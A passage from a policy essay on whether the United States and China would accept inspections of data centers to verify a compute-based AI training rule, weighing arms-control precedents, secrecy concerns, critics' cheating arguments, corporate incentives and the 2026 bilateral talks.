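Baker considers the difficulties one at a time, which makes the problem look somewhat easier than it is. Governments have accepted the risks of letting inspectors near warheads, centrifuges or chemical processes, but none has accepted all of these risks at one site from its main rival. Baker acknowledges that governments would probably tolerate less cost and trouble for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least until they take its dangers more seriously. The argument shows that secrecy need not block an agreement,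 but it doesn't show that governments would sign one.

Baker describes a nuclear precedent that might reduce resistance from generals. START let either side suspend almost the entire inspection system while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. A similar clause for AI would assure an army that foreigners would not be watching its computing on the eve of a war. But a government could also use the clause to hide the training run that most worried its rival.

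### Does AI's reach rule out every kind of inspection?

In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe repeat their earlier point that nuclear inspections revealed little about the rest of a country's armed forces or economy, whereas AI inspections could expose weaknesses in both. They call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed when applied to general-purpose models, and they expect this risk of exposure to remain a barrier whatever the political conditions.

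Vaynman and Volpe's case depends on what inspectors would have to see. They think effective checks would probably require countries to disclose their algorithms, their training data and how they use AI. That is a reasonable assumption for a rule about military AI, but under the example rule, inspectors would only need to check how much computation a training run used and whether the country declared it.

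Most of the argument therefore doesn't apply to counting chips. A count would help a rival estimate a country's capacity, but it would not reveal a flaw in a weapon or a company's training methods. Vaynman and Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology partly because nuclear technology has "observable infrastructure", but large data centers have that too. However, a count alone can't show whether anyone broke the rule.

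Filtered checks could show that and avoid most of the disclosure that worries Vaynman and Volpe. Their chapter mentions attempts to solve the disclosure problem with technology only in a footnote and doesn't assess them. If a host could prove that inspectors had received only a yes or no, it would matter much less how many secrets were on the same chips. But until somebody builds a filter that both governments trust, a government that wants more than a chip count has to consider opening its workload records. Vaynman and Volpe have the stronger argument when those records are unfiltered.

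### How suspicion can feed itself

Even a modest arrangement might become more intrusive. Daley describes a loop in which the host restricts access because it fears spying, and the restrictions leave doubt about its compliance. That doubt leads to demands for more access, which increase the fear of spying.

For example, suppose a host agrees to report every hour how busy the chips are at a site as powerful as the one in Abilene. Its intelligence agency then points out that a rival could use the reports to work out when the company starts its big experiments, so the host offers daily averages instead. At top speed, the site could reach the example rule's assumed threshold of 10^26 calculations in about 14 hours. If the chips then sat idle for the other 10, the average for the day would be

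14 ÷ 24 ≈ 58%.

A site that answered customers' questions at 58% of capacity all day would report the same figure, and only hourly reports would distinguish the two cases. Opponents of the agreement in the other country point this out, and their government asks for workload records to find out what the site was doing. Those records would reveal far more than the hourly reports did, so the host is now more worried than it was at the start.

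According to Daley, better AI tools and training methods can speed up the loop by increasing both the host's fears and critics' doubts. Daley expects some technical objections to be about real defects and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

Nobody has observed this loop in talks about AI, and weapons negotiators have sometimes escaped it. In the INF talks, the United States scaled back its demands, and both it and the Soviet Union accepted some remaining doubt because they wanted the treaty.

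Daley proposes to slow the cycle in which alleged loopholes lead to demands for more access by having a panel that both sides trust test each one. The two governments would agree in advance on what kinds of cheating to consider, the panel's funding would be public, and other scientists would repeat its work. Anyone who wanted more access would then need evidence from such a test. This would not satisfy people who oppose any agreement, but they would find it harder to present a remote possibility as a proven defect.

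### Would China cheat?

Some American critics oppose any agreement. Dodge, who studies security policy at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that China favors limits on AI for two reasons. They say Beijing "intends to cheat", because it knows that American law would make American companies comply while the Communist Party could let Chinese ones ignore the rules. They also say China is behind in leading models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking technology and access to cloud computing.

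They offer no direct evidence of what Beijing intends. They argue instead from China's conduct under trade agreements and from two historical examples, Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union. They say other countries knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond. The German example is a serious warning about enforcement, but it doesn't show that inspectors would miss a violation.

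The Soviet example is mixed. After signing the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors, the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons program. The record is much better under the INF Treaty, START and New START, which all had extensive inspections. Baker found only one accusation of serious secret cheating under these three treaties. It came 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect and 13 years after its inspections ended, when the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a missile the treaty banned. Some cheating may have gone undetected, but the record suggests that suspicion of a rival is a reason to insist on good inspections.

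Distrust of China is nevertheless a real obstacle. According to OPB's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), the United States has long suspected that China and Russia carry out experiments that set off a small nuclear chain reaction. Inspectors can't check because the comprehensive test ban, which would provide for inspections, isn't in force. An American senator who believes the accusation will probably expect similar behavior at Chinese data centers.

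Dodge and Hochberg also call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then help with an online fraud, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. This is a good objection to rules about how people use a model, but it is weaker against the example rule, which concerns the amount of calculation. The rule also doesn't cap training, so China could not use it to slow American companies down.

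Inspectors would even collect some information that would help their preferred policy. They call current export controls leaky and cite three men charged in Singapore with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A chip count in China might show where such servers went.

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that denying China chips will work at all. They cite DeepSeek's models as evidence that China is catching up despite the controls. Both pairs of authors agree that arms control is unsuited to AI, but they disagree about whether the United States has a lasting lead to protect.

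### American resistance

At American sites, the leading companies' research methods and unreleased models are the secrets most likely to cause resistance. Secret military work is easier to keep away from inspectors because it already runs on separate hardware, and publicly traded companies already publish some of the remaining information.

Fear of attack should also matter less than it did in the historical cases. An American president doesn't have to worry that inspectors are helping to plan a coup, and the country has too many large data centers for an enemy to disable them all easily. But distrust of the inspectors would be much stronger. Congress required FBI agents to accompany even chemical weapons inspectors.

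The biggest question is what the United States would gain from inspections. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), called the lead of American laboratories the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. He thought China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the technology around them. Officials who believe this would see little reason to give up secrets in exchange for warning of Chinese training runs. They might change their minds if a Chinese model surprised them or they became less sure how much computing power China had.

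The US Congress could also resist inspections after a president had agreed to them. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators who shared Dodge and Hochberg's view could stop one. A less formal arrangement could avoid that vote, but the next president could abandon it more easily.

### Chinese resistance

China would probably gain more from the example rule than the United States, because it is behind and would get warning of American progress. But it would also reveal more in a chip count, since less about its industry is public, and a low total would expose the kind of weakness Britain hid in the 1930s.

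China may also resist inspections out of concern for the Communist Party's security. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) notes that China sees the risks of AI partly in terms of regime and party security. If a data center also ran censorship or surveillance systems, its workload records could show how the party watches citizens. Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup shows how strongly a government may resist an inspection that could expose what keeps it in power, although nothing suggests that China's leaders face a comparable threat.

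China has opened sensitive sites before. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) describes how a Chinese nuclear physicist who had visited Los Alamos in 1978 later arranged for American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities. The Americans learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels at the test site, and the United States later used that information. The visits show that China can relax its secrecy without a treaty, but they also give Chinese officials a good example of how a friendly tour may harm the host.

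Beijing rejects three-way nuclear talks with the United States and Russia as unfair because both have much bigger arsenals, and it says the countries with the most weapons should cut first, according to 观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), a Chinese news report. China could similarly ask the country with the most AI chips to open its data centers first. A deal that relaxed some American chip controls might overcome that objection, but Washington would have to give up the policy that Dodge and Hochberg want to strengthen.

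Washington and Beijing would therefore probably object to different things. Washington could tolerate a chip count at a commercial site more easily than a search of a missile base, but Beijing might object to the count as much as to some weapons inspections. Both would have strong reasons to refuse to share unfiltered workload records, which would expose more unrelated activity than any inspection the United States and the Soviet Union accepted at their missile bases.

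### Companies that could block or help an agreement

The American and Soviet governments could open their missile bases to inspectors without asking a company's permission. Most data centers have private owners, and those owners often can't consent on behalf of the companies using them. For example, Oracle might let inspectors count racks at Abilene, but the workload records there concern OpenAI.

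American companies can lobby Congress to reject an agreement or fill it with exemptions. They could also weaken it after it passed by handing over late or incomplete logs. Chinese companies have fewer public ways to oppose their government, and Beijing could probably order them to admit inspectors, so the Communist Party's view would matter more than theirs.

Vaynman and Volpe give three commercial reasons companies might cooperate with restrictions on AI. Governments might pay more for products that meet the rules, companies that refused might lose access to valuable markets, and states could cover some of the cost of compliance. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, an AI agreement could penalize refusal, for example by letting only inspected companies buy the best chips from member countries.

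Vaynman and Volpe propose a milder measure than inspections, an "AI cartel" in which leading countries and companies would set common standards to make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI. A company could accept special hardware for its military customers and still refuse to let foreign inspectors read its logs. The incentives Vaynman and Volpe describe would have to be larger to win consent to inspections.

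AI companies have at least shown interest in the subject. Baker wrote the 2023 report mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, and Anthropic later let in METR's evaluators, though on its own terms. A company falling behind might favor inspections more than a leader would, since it would have fewer secrets to lose and might hope the rules would restrain its competitors.

### What the 2026 talks reveal

Bessent said the AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in September 2026 were meant to move the two leading AI powers "from opaque to more transparency." But Lonergan points out that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification, and calls them voluntary confidence-building measures. A government can report an accident through the channel without letting anyone check the report.

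Such measures sometimes come before inspections, but the wait can be long. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline in 1963, and American inspectors did not arrive at a Soviet missile factory until 1988. The AI dialogue shows that both governments want to talk about some risks, but it shows almost nothing about whom they would let into a data center.

The talks on nuclear sites are slightly more informative, because they concern physical access. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration was pushing for reciprocal visits. China had raised the idea first, according to a source cited in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), and the discussions covered American national laboratories, their Chinese equivalents, and nuclear test sites.

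These contacts about visiting each other's nuclear facilities were informal, and 观察者网 stresses that the two governments had not agreed to inspections. Trump and Xi did not discuss the visits when they met in September, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), a Russian state news agency's summary of Western reports. A host can plan a visit around what it wants to show. In March 2026, for instance, China took diplomats from nearly 20 countries around a retired nuclear plant in Chongqing. An inspector looking for a secret training run would need access to a working site and some freedom to choose what to check. China's interest in visits makes it harder to argue that Beijing would refuse foreigners on principle, but it doesn't show that Beijing would accept that kind of search.

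President Trump's statements on AI regulation in November 2026 were mixed. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On November 19, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". At the same gathering in Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

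The second statement makes an inspection agreement less likely soon, since inspectors need a rule to check. But Trump was talking about regulation, and a president who worries about falling behind might be more open to a reciprocal warning agreement that leaves both countries free to train larger models. Public remarks can also differ from what officials are doing. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Xi's appeal is also weak evidence of whether China would accept inspections, because a leader can support human control of AI without letting foreigners check it.

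Data center inspections would do little to verify the promise Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen about human control of military AI. Officers make the decisions in a command post, and the chips would do much the same work whether or not the promise was kept. AsiaOne reports that Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips the same week, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The two governments can evidently agree on a principle while still seeking to deny each other computing power.

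A joint technical trial would be better evidence of how much governments would resist inspections. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. Much of that work came before governments agreed on the treaty. Daley wants an AI version to move faster, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises by scientists, companies and government agencies. If American and Chinese engineers tried to count chips or test a filter together at one working data center, each government would have to decide which rooms and records to keep closed.
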